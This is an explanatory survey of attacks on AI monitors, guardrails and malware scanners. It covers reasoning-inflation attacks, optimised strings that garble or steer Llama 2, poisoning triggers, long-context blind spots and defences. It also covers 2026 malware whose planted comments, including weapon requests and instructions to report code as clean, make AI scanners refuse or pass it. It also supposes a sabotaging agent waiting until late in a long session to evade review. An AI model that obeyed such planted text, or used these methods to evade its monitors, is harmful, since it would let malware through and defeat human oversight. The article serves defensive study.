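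Another test sent 20 requests a minute to a local service running the 7-billion-parameter model. When one request in ten was an attack, unfinished requests piled up, the wait for the first token doubled or tripled, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to less than 60. Even 1% of attack traffic caused visible fluctuations. If an attack request takes 31.5 times the normal work, a 10% share raises the average work per request to about four times normal, and a 1% share raises it by about 30%.

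These experiments all used general assistants answering questions or writing programs, so they don't show by themselves that monitors are affected. A monitor has its own instructions around the hostile text, and many monitors write little or no reasoning. Miao and colleagues say their attack works less well on chat models without explicit reasoning. Researchers also tried earlier methods of this type on a guardrail and found that they slowed it very little.

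### Output caps and detectors

Miao and colleagues tested common defences in 50-minute simulations of a service where an attacker with 20 accounts sent 10% of the requests. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Requests running at once | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack without a defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
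| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limits on requests and tokens per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Perplexity filter on inputs | 11.0 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| Repetition detector on outputs | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Language model that judges the reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |
| Stopping requests that look like attacks | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

The harm to other users was small in absolute terms. Even without a defence, the first token came within about 40 milliseconds, and the attack filled only 17% of the graphics card's cache. If the last column gives the speed of a single request, a 424-token answer would take 7.0 seconds under attack and 5.4 without it. A monitor would miss its deadline only if it had very little time to spare. The request that carries the attack is delayed much longer.

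Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. The repetition detector caught less than 5% of the attacks and led to temporary bans on three accounts, yet the number of running requests fell by almost half. Stopping suspicious requests early left more requests running than using no defence, even though requests arrived at a similar rate. Miao and colleagues explain that new attack requests took up the freed capacity, but this doesn't explain why the number of running requests increased.

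An output cap is the most dependable of these measures because it limits generation without the need to recognise an attack. An assistant's cap has to be high, since some users need long answers. At 50 tokens a second, a cap of 8,192 tokens allows 164 seconds of generation. A monitor's operator can set a much lower cap, such as 500 tokens, which would limit generation to 10 seconds. The system then needs a rule for handling items when the cap cuts off the verdict.

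Repetition detectors look for text that repeats word for word or compresses unusually well. This works for some kinds of drift, but under the Chatter Attack the model repeated the same argument in new words. A language model that judged the reasoning missed up to 65.6% of the attacks, because long malicious reasoning looks much like long legitimate reasoning. Both detectors examined only finished outputs, after an attack had already used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average. A detector that runs during generation could save some of those tokens.

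Operators can also ask the model to be brief. Zhang and colleagues point out that most methods against overthinking aim to save money on ordinary requests, and few address deliberate attacks. On GSM8K, two prompts that asked for concise reasoning cut the average output under the Chatter attack from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and 5,088. PD³F, a system built to resist such attacks, cut it to 6,698. Even 5,088 tokens was 12 times the normal length. The defenses also lowered accuracy under attack from 70.4% to between 25% and 56%.

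### Filters on the input

A perplexity filter rejects text that is too improbable according to a language model. It can catch gibberish such as Engorgio's strings, but Dong and colleagues found that it also rejected too many legitimate queries, because real queries vary so much. A filter on a monitor's input would probably have the same problem, since monitors often have to read code, logs and encoded data.

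Fluent attacks are even harder to filter. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open guardrails, and none flagged their decoys, which contain nothing harmful. Rewording the documents reduced the reasoning to 0.5–1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy was 40–50%, compared with 60% without an attack. The researchers also had a language model remove material irrelevant to the user's question. When the decoy was closely tied to the document's content, this removed the extra reasoning but also lost facts the assistant needed. With more generic decoys, reasoning stayed at about six times its normal length and no answers were correct. Neither method suits a monitor well, because the removed or reworded text may be the evidence the monitor is supposed to find.

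*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) puts three filters in front of the model it protects. It compares each query with a database of known attacks, searches the query for known attack strings, and then has a language model decide whether the query is meant to waste computation. A query reaches the protected model only if it passes all three checks.

SHIELD can repair its defenses only after an attack gets through and causes excessive output. Another component then tests parts of the query on an isolated copy of the model to find which part is responsible, and adds the result to the database. For a new type of attack, SHIELD also searches for better instructions for the language model that makes the final check. On one set of attacks, this search improved detection by about 30 percentage points.

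The table compares how well SHIELD, a perplexity filter, and a single language model used as a filter protect LLaMA 2. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack prompts | Perplexity filter | Language model alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text (AutoDoS) | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| Gibberish (GCG-DoS) | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
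| Gibberish (RL-GOAL) | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |
| Partly fluent (EOGen) | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |

SHIELD's main advantage is on fluent attacks. On gibberish and partly fluent prompts, the perplexity filter scored within four points of SHIELD, and once slightly higher. The filter's good scores don't necessarily contradict Dong and colleagues' complaint about false positives, because the scores depend on which harmless queries the researchers include. An F1 score also doesn't measure how many harmless queries a filter would block in normal use, where attacks are rare.

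The comparison with known attacks takes 97 milliseconds, the string search 63, and the language model's decision 1,600. Sivaroopan and colleagues stress the time saved when one of the quick checks catches an attack. But a harmless query has to pass all three checks, which adds about 1.8 seconds if they run one after another. An inline monitor that normally answers in four seconds would take over 40% longer on every harmless item.

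The language model inside SHIELD is a monitor that reads hostile text, and Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make it generate too much, too. They suggest giving it a tight token limit, which is possible because it doesn't write anything for users. If a query pushes it to that limit, the system could flag the query as suspicious and store it for review, so the check would fail closed.

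## Strings that garble or weaken a model's answers

A monitor that stops on time may still return garbled text, or well-formed verdicts that mean little and raise no error. A competence-degrading attack is an input meant to make a model's answers worse in general, without steering them to a chosen answer.

### What optimised strings did to Llama 2

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, showed that strings that look meaningless can do much more than get a chatbot to answer forbidden questions. Their main target was Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. For most goals they chose a target text, such as the promise of a refund, and searched for the string *x* that minimised the average of

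−log P(target | text before, *x*, text after)

over many surrounding texts. Because of the averaging, one string can work in conversations that played no part in the search. The search uses the model's gradients, which estimate how each possible change of token would affect the score. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. This requires a copy of the model.

They sampled 50 answers for each string and measured how much of the target text appeared in them.

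| Goal | Size of Llama 2 model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Promise a refund, against instructions | 7 billion parameters | 100% |
| Promise a refund, against instructions | 70 billion | 41% |
| Reveal its hidden instructions | 7 billion | 90% |
| Reveal them and email them to the attacker | 7 billion | 55% |
| State false facts and elaborate on them | 7 billion | 83% |

All of these attacks steer the model to a chosen text, but other strings in the study come closer to disabling it. One raised the average reply from 128 to 6,019 tokens. Geiping and colleagues had optimised it to make the model repeat a short phrase, which worked better than suppressing the stop token directly. Once the repetition had broken the usual chat format, the reply continued as gibberish. Other strings made the model refuse, or stop before writing anything, regardless of the text before them. A monitor that stopped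 at once would quickly return an empty reply, which would not trigger a time limit or an output cap.

They also tried to push a model's internal values beyond the range that its number format can hold, but failed. On a server that processes many requests together, one such overflow could invalidate the answers to all of them, including the monitor's verdicts on other people's requests.

Long texts are harder to force than short ones. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the same kind of search on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, another open model. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 91% of the strings produced the target text when it had at most ten tokens, but fewer than 20% did when it had more than 22. After some of the failures, the model wrote about something else or tried to explain the strange text. Such failures might still be enough for an attacker who only wants a monitor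 to return no verdict, but this is a guess, because the study didn't test monitors.

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a trigger instead of searching for one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) summarise joint work by their Oxford group, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. A monitor built on such a model might inherit the trigger, unless later training removed it.

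Llama 2 is an old model, but the Chatter Attack shows that optimised strings still work on more recent open reasoning models, at least for lengthening their output. For the strongest commercial models, most of the evidence is about ordinary readable text that makes them less accurate.

### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that people would ignore but that would make a model get maths problems wrong. They started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, and had another model add distracting text to them. V3 then failed on 574 of the altered problems, and DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also failed on 114 of those. An addition can change the right answer, so the researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that about 60% had kept their original meaning. From the successful additions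 they picked three sentences that can follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question that suggests a wrong number.

They then tested the sentences on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, or 2.8 times its usual rate. These figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives each problem three chances to go wrong. If errors were independent, three attempts at an error rate of 1.5% would give

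1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

even if the sentences had no effect. Errors are not really independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so chance probably explains only part of the rise. The figures for single sentences are a better guide. On R1, the suggested number doubled the error rate and the advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat fact left it unchanged, and multiplied the smaller model's rate by only 1.24, although the paper's summary says that it more than doubles errors. The numbers are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

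Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found bigger losses in a larger study, *Lost in the Noise*, which used eleven benchmarks covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They combined each question with a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
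|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |

These are harmonic means, which low scores pull down sharply, so large falls on a few benchmarks explain much of the overall drop. With misleading passages, Gemini's score fell from 74.8 to 25.2 on a simulated retail service desk, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths.

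Accuracy fell as the models used more reasoning tokens, apparently because they gave more weight to the distracting text. Prompting did little for a small Qwen model, whose score changed by between −6% and +2% depending on the added text. Training that rewarded the model for identifying the useful material worked better, raising its score with misleading passages from 24.6 to 33.4.

An attacker who has tampered with a model can also make it answer badly on cue. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes training reasoning models to skip their reasoning whenever a trigger appears. In one version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model skipped its reasoning 98% of the time when given the trigger. It wrote an average of 16 tokens with the trigger and 1,567 without it. The triggered answers were wrong, but a parser would accept them because their format was normal. A record of output lengths would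 show the change.

### The same effect in monitors

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy in monitors too. It tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models with instructions to act as guardrails. Each model classified 6,795 harmful queries, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts, with 90% of those changes from right to wrong. Out of every 100 harmful queries, the passages made it miss about 22 that it had caught before and catch about 2 that it had missed.

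Random passages also changed verdicts, and a single passage was responsible for most of the effect. When the guardrails judged models' answers instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed. On harmless queries, though, most changes corrected false alarms. The passages seem to have biased the guardrails towards "safe" rather than made them answer at random. Either effect would help an attacker, who wouldn't need to write anything suspicious.

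Long transcripts weaken even much stronger monitors. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 check transcripts of coding agents' work. When dangerous actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The models had to answer "true" or "false" on the first line, so a miss looked the same as a correct "false". More reasoning usually helped, unlike in Lee and colleagues' tests. Reminders placed throughout the transcript also helped, but only with obvious attacks. An agent intent on sabotage wouldn't need a special string, because it could wait until late in a long session.

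Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found a different problem in artificially lengthened records of an agent making bank transfers. They measured the "suspicion gap",

average score of malicious runs − average score of harmless runs.

Beyond 30,000 tokens the gap was negative, so the monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. Moving the alarm threshold is unlikely to fix this. It isn't clear why these monitors came to rate harmless runs as too suspicious while Martin and Roger's missed attacks, but the two studies used different tasks and kinds of score.

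Tests on short transcripts may not reveal the weakness. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. Average performance across all seven declined smoothly with length, although no individual monitor's did.

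Judges that score other models' answers have similar trouble with unfamiliar text. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing only the style of the answers can raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24, or 24 more misses for every 100 harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges averaged only slightly better than 50%, and changing the threshold didn't help much.

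This result probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. The attacks also targeted the models that wrote the answers, and only some of the attacks used feedback from a judge. Still, judges used to check whether an attack worked have to classify this kind of answer.

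### Guardrails that stop classifying

The garbled output in Geiping and colleagues' tests came from a chatbot. Some guardrails fail to give a verdict even when the prompt contains no optimised string. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Two of them sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case Nemotron played the part of a customer service agent, and in another Granite wrote a fake news article. Young suspects this happens because both guardrails began as general chat models and certain prompts bring back their old behaviour.

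Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guardrail itself writes harmful text. In most systems, only a parser reads the guardrail's output, so the immediate problem is the missing verdict. A loose parser might even extract a verdict from the conversational reply. Young's parser fell back on searching for words that suggest refusal or permission, which Young acknowledges may have caused some errors. The rates above are approximate because software identified these replies by their length and conversational style, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

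Unfamiliar instructions had a similar effect. When Young tried seven styles of instruction, including those written for other guardrails, 13–21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable classification. An operator who changes a monitor's prompt should therefore check how often the parser fails and how accurate the verdicts are.

### Averages that leave out missing verdicts

People also use judges to estimate how often something harmful happens. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are harmful. It returns nothing readable on 30 of the harmful ones and classifies all the others correctly. If the analyst drops the failures, the reported rate is

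20 / (1,000 − 30) = 2.1%,

while the true rate is 5%. Dropping the failures would be fine if harmful and harmless transcripts were equally likely to cause them. Here, 60% of the harmful transcripts caused a failure and none of the harmless ones did. An attack on the judge would create this pattern, and so would any harmful material that the judge tends to refuse.

The analyst can instead report bounds. With *n* transcripts, *h* judged harmful and *m* without a verdict, the rate lies between

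*h* / *n* and (*h* + *m*) / *n*.

The lower bound is the rate if every unread transcript is harmless, and the upper bound is the rate if every one is harmful. In the example, the bounds are 20 / 1,000 = 2% and 50 / 1,000 = 5%, so the range includes the true rate. The bounds account only for missing verdicts, and the range would need to be wider if some readable verdicts were wrong.

The width of the range is *m* / *n*, or 3 percentage points. The 3% failure rate is higher than the share of transcripts that the judge flagged, which is 2%. The analyst can narrow the range by having people read the 30 failures, which takes far less work than checking all 1,000 transcripts.

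The treatment of missing verdicts can greatly affect how many harmful prompts get through. Young's study gives two miss rates for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B on harmful prompts, 12.5% in the text and 51% in a chart, probably because the lower figure counts only prompts that the guardrail explicitly allowed, while the higher one also counts those with no readable verdict. If so, a system that blocks prompts with no readable verdict would let through about one harmful prompt in eight, while one that allows them would let through about half.

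Leaving a whole monitor out of the results can also hide the problem. She and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B, when set to reason at length, ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. They explained this and reported only the larger model's results for that setting. That avoids a biased average, but the 20% failure rate is the most important result for anyone planning to use the smaller model as a guardrail.

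### Perplexity checks, fixed formats and repeated runs

A perplexity filter may miss a short string of gibberish in a long document, because perplexity averages over all the tokens:

exp(average of −log P(token)).

Suppose the negative log-probability is 3 for each ordinary token and 10 for each token in the string. A 2,000-token document has a perplexity of about 20.1 without the string and only 21.5 if 20 of its tokens belong to the string. The filter should therefore score short stretches separately, although this gives it more chances to raise false alarms. It won't help against Wikipedia passages or a long record of normal work, because that text isn't improbable.

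Constrained output formats deal with unreadable answers by preventing them. At each step, the software allows only tokens that fit the format, such as "allow" or "block". This works well when a healthy monitor would otherwise add stray words around its verdict. If an attack has garbled the model, however, the format converts a visible failure into an invisible one. Suppose the model gives "allow" a probability of 0.0014, "block" 0.0006, and all other text the remaining 0.998. The software discards the other text and rescales:

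P(allow) = 0.0014 / (0.0014 + 0.0006) = 0.7.

The log then shows a fairly confident "allow" from a model that was about to write something else. To avoid this, the software can record the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling (0.002 here) and treat a very low total as a missing verdict. The format could also include an answer such as "cannot judge", but a model disrupted by the string may not choose it.

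A monitor distracted by 800,000 tokens of harmless work may choose the wrong answer even when its probabilities for "true" and "false" add up to nearly 1. Checking that total therefore doesn't detect lost competence. Neither does requiring a fixed format, which ensures only that the monitor gives an answer.

Running the monitor several times can help with random failures. If each run independently fails to produce a verdict 20% of the time, all three of three runs fail only 0.8% of the time. But some inputs cause failures much more often than others, and at a temperature of 0 a second run will normally repeat the first. Geiping and colleagues' best strings worked in all 50 samples, so repetition alone would not have stopped them.

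Changing the input slightly between runs is a more promising defence. Removing one token from Cherepanova and Zou's strings cut the strings' success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%. But they counted only exact reproductions of the target text as successes, so an altered string might still garble a monitor's output. An attacker could also optimise a string to survive such changes. A monitor for code can't safely ignore punctuation, because it may determine what a command does.

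If several runs or monitors disagree, the system can hold the item for review. Agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right, since judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Averaging their scores didn't fix the problem. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on items that the other judges all got wrong, which suggests that the judges shared weaknesses. Canaries can expose such errors, but only if they are as long and cluttered as the material the monitor normally reads.

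## Malware that makes AI scanners refuse to answer

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the hostile inputs. In 2026, malware authors began adding text to real malicious software, apparently to keep AI scanners from reaching a verdict. By October, Fetterman (2026) was using the term "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* for the ways malware authors try to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis.

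Older tricks of this kind tried to make the scanner judge the code safe. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package uploaded in February 2024 to npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It imitated a popular add-on for checking code and contained a sentence instructing AI models to forget what they knew and accept the code as legitimate. People had downloaded the package 18,988 times, although that doesn't show that the sentence fooled any scanner.

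### The June 2026 packages

In early June 2026, the security company Socket found malware in packages on PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. According to SC Media, Socket reported 37 infected files from 19 packages on June 7 and 23 more the next day. Some of the packages were new versions of established bioinformatics tools, while others had names similar to those of popular packages, such as "rsquests" for "requests". The malware stole passwords and keys from developers' machines and build servers, including credentials that would let the attackers publish more infected packages.

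Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of the main malicious file. Computers skip comments when they run code, so this one had no effect on the malware. It contained fake system instructions and material that a model's safety rules forbid. SC Media reports that the comment included requests for help producing biological and nuclear weapons. Socket concluded that the comment was meant to make a language model refuse, or to confuse it, before it reached the code underneath.

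Other researchers described the text differently. StepSecurity found that it contained instructions for models to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample for the security company JFrog and stressed that its opening text contained no request for a safe verdict. These accounts may concern different versions of the file. The same text could also have either effect, since a model that obeyed it would report a clean package and one that refused would report nothing.

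It isn't clear who was responsible for the malware. It belongs to the family of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that appeared in npm packages in September 2025. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* links the early waves to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence. But the group published the worm's complete source code on May 12, 2026, so anyone could have built the June version.

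The campaign names don't settle the question either, because sources use them differently. Zscaler uses "Miasma" for a wave in March and "Hades" for waves in May and June. StepSecurity uses "Hades" for the June wave but attributes it to the "Miasma threat actor". Cohen calls the JFrog sample just "Shai-Hulud".

### GuardBreaker

At the end of August, ESET reported finding a similar comment in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named the technique GuardBreaker. The comment, which asked for help building a nuclear weapon, was in a Windows script that downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware.

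ESET attributes the attack to UAC-0099, a group it describes as Russia-aligned. It says no other group uses MATCHBOIL, which makes this attribution firmer than any for the June packages. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* goes further and calls the group Russian state hackers. It adds that researchers had previously seen the group break into networks and pass selected targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described the infection chain in a July advisory.

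In other recent attacks, UAC-0099's malware checked whether the victim's computer was running common analysis tools. ESET sees the comment as a similar precaution, and infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. ESET doesn't report that the target used one, or that the comment stopped any scan.

### How a refusal becomes a pass

A simple AI scanner puts the suspicious file into a prompt after an instruction such as "decide whether this file is malicious". The model receives both as one continuous text and cannot reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins.

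Many providers also run a guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks the model's inputs and outputs. If the guardrail classifies part of the file as a forbidden request, it stops the model and returns a refusal instead of the analysis. The model may also refuse on its own.

A scanner with a loose parser, which only looks for reported problems, will then pass the package. If the planted text causes a refusal with probability *r*, and the model misses the malware with probability *m* when it does finish, the chance that the package passes is

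*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

With *m* = 10% and *r* = 80%, the malware has an 82% chance of passing a scanner that lets refused files through, compared with 10% without the planted text. If the scanner instead holds every refused file for review, the chance of passing without review is (1 − *r*) × *m*, or 2%, so the planted text makes the malware easier to catch.

Cohen points out that a guardrail judges the whole input at once, so the planted text would cause a refusal even at the end of the file. Its position matters more for an agent that reads a file in stages, because text at the top can stop the agent before it has read any code.

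### JFrog's test of models and access routes

Cohen gave one infected file to several models in four common setups: chatbots, APIs (the interfaces that software uses to call a model), Claude Code, and a local machine. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every case. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but its API blocked the response. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen, an open model, read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

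Gemini's split result suggests that the guardrail caused the difference, rather than the model's ability to recognise malware. It also means that testing a file in a chatbot may not show how a scanner built on the same model will respond, since scanners normally use the API.

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis that identified the suspicious command, the disguised code and the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the analysis with a refusal. Socket and ESET describe the attackers' aim as stopping the model before it reaches the malicious code. In these runs, the model had already detected the code, but the user never received the finding.

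The test used only one file, and Cohen cautions that the results apply to particular app and API settings at the time and will change as providers adjust their guardrails. The test also used general-purpose models rather than complete scanning products, which may use other settings or remove comments first.

In *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, Tom's Hardware describes another trial, in which an X user asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file and the chat paused. Tom's Hardware calls this unscientific and assumes that dedicated malware scanners will be better configured. It is more worried about a developer casually asking a chatbot whether a new package is safe.

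### Refusals that arrive as normal responses

A scanner can hold refused files only if its code recognises a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a request to Claude can end in a refusal.

| Source of the refusal | What the software receives | Does a check for errors catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety classifier that stops the answer | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | No |
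| Validation of the input | An error code | Yes |
| The model itself | Ordinary text | No |

The stop reason is a field that records why the model stopped writing. When a safety classifier intervenes, this field is set to "refusal", but the response still has a success status code. Anthropic therefore warns that monitoring only error rates will miss these refusals. Refused requests in a batch also come back marked "succeeded". If a batch scan of 1,000 packages includes 12 refusals, the summary will show 1,000 successes and no errors.

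Code that checks the stop reason will detect the classifier's refusals, which also come with details such as the policy category. If the model writes the refusal itself, the stop reason won't show it, and only a strict parser will detect it.

The scanner also has to check the stop reason before it looks for a verdict. A classifier can stop an answer partway through, and the response may then include the text written up to that point. A loose parser could mistake a remark such as "the first function is harmless" for a verdict on the whole file. The partial answer may still be useful to a human reviewer, especially if the model had already begun to describe the malware.

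Sending the same request again usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic advises retrying on a different Claude model. That might not help with this malware, since every Claude setup in Cohen's test refused. A local model or one from another provider might finish the scan.

Falling back to another model is also risky, because an attacker who can trigger a refusal can influence which model checks the file. If the fallback model is weaker, the planted text sends the malware to a model that is more likely to miss it. The scanner should at least record that the first model refused, even when the second returns "clean".

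### Anthropic's refusal test string

Before the June attacks, an even simpler way to make Claude refuse was to use a fixed string that always triggered a refusal. Anthropic had published it so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string also worked in untrusted text, such as a web form, retrieved document, log file or shared chat. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this as of May 2026.

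One copy of the string could cause many refusals, because applications often resend the whole conversation with each request. Once the string was in the history, every later request failed until someone removed it or reset the conversation. If a monitor reread an agent's growing record before each action, one copy early in the session would have disabled all the later checks.

Frichette gives the example of a customer who plants the string in their own sessions to stop an automated compliance check from reviewing them. An attacker could also use the string to learn that a product was built on Claude, which would help them prepare other attacks. Frichette links to a report of malware that used the technique, which had therefore spread beyond demonstrations.

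Frichette recommends removing the test string from untrusted text and raising an alert when refusals suddenly increase. Removing a fixed string is easy, but no list could cover every possible request for help with weapons. Anthropic could disable the test string without weakening any safeguard, but it can't as easily make Claude's classifiers ignore requests about nuclear weapons, because a user could then hide a real request inside a file.

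### Filling the context window

The npm package that ESET describes fills most of its main file with a short phrase to exploit the limit on how much a model can read. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), which summarises Socket's blog posts, covers what is probably the same package. According to the summary, the file combined repeated comments, false instructions and text likely to trigger a refusal. Socket thought the package might be a protest or a joke.

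If the phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 repetitions add 200,000 tokens, enough to fill some models' context windows. The models in *Classifier Context Rot* had context windows at least four times that size, but they missed more attacks in material this long than in shorter material.

If a file is too long for the model and the scanning software sends it whole anyway, the service will normally return an error, which an operator can see. If the software cuts the file to fit, the verdict may cover only the padding.

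Padding made of thousands of identical lines is easy to remove, because an ordinary script can collapse them before a model reads them. Legitimate code makes better padding because it varies and the scanner can't simply discard it.

### Cloudflare's test of text that claims to be safe

Cloudflare (2026) measured how well text can persuade AI scanners to judge code benign. In March 2026, its researchers found a script on Workers, the company's service for running customers' code, that contained thousands of lines of notices in several languages telling AI reviewers the code was safe. The researchers then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, and asked seven models to classify them. They varied the number of notices and used five languages, making 18,400 model calls in total.

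On average, the notices had little effect. The seven models detected a mean of 68% of the scripts without notices, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. Individual models varied much more. One of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices, while another rose from 65% to 91% with 1,000 because it treated so many claims of innocence as a sign of fraud. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the study doesn't show whether the models that caught more would also have flagged more harmless scripts.

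The size of the script mattered far more, as the table shows.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The models could read between 376 KB and 2.8 MB at once, so none could read a whole script larger than 3 MB. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code in files that fit, when thousands of lines from legitimate code libraries surrounded it.

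Cloudflare also describes a "bypass zone". When notices made up less than 1% of a script, detection averaged 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. Cloudflare takes this as evidence that a few subtle notices work best, but size probably explains most of the difference. A single notice of 1 KB already exceeds 1% of any script under 100 KB, so this group would consist mostly of larger scripts. Without any notices, the average detection rate for the 64 scripts over 100 KB was

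(18 × 100% + 3 × 70.8% + 10 × 70.0% + 33 × 17.6%) / 64 = 51.5%.

This is close to the rate in the bypass zone, even though nobody had added anything to the scripts. The notices may still have had a small effect on the largest scripts, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%.

Some of the notices disabled a model instead of persuading it. Given 1,000 or more notices, two of the three strongest models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals. A system that fails open would then let the script through.

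These two models' detection rates rose at the same time, from 67% to 76% and from 62% to 75%. If those rates exclude malformed responses, as Cloudflare's analysis of comment ratios does, part of the increase may come from which responses were excluded.

### Conventional detection and the defenders' advice

The planted text doesn't affect scanners that don't use a language model. Socket writes that pattern-matching rules, checks for random-looking data, code parsing and rules about a program's behaviour still work on the June malware. Cohen lists three signs of malware that anyone could have found in the JFrog sample without AI. The package ran a script during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything. It decoded a long disguised string and executed it. It also depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no apparent reason.

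This is good evidence that conventional methods can catch the malware, but neither company measured how often they do. The attackers also tried to evade those methods. Socket found that some packages hid the code that starts the malware in compiled files, which a review of the Python source would miss. Another package contained only a loader that searched the computer for the malicious file, so a detection rule that requires both parts together could miss it. Tom's Hardware says the malware reportedly erases itself when it detects a sandbox.

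Socket's AI scanner flagged the package with the separate loader. But that package didn't include the file with the weapons text, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can withstand that text.

The companies agree on how to handle missing verdicts. Zscaler advises defenders to "treat absence of verdict as a signal, not a pass", and Cohen recommends sending any file the model refuses to analyze to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. ESET adds that no single model should be able to declare code safe on its own. Its head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some of the other layers of defense may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

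A scanner's refusal can itself be evidence that a package is malicious. Suppose that 5% of malicious packages cause a refusal, but only 0.1% of harmless ones do. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by 50. If one package in 10,000 is malicious, about one in 200 refused packages will be. That justifies a closer look, but permanently blocking every refused package would mostly affect harmless ones, such as legitimate security tools whose contents trigger the same safeguards.

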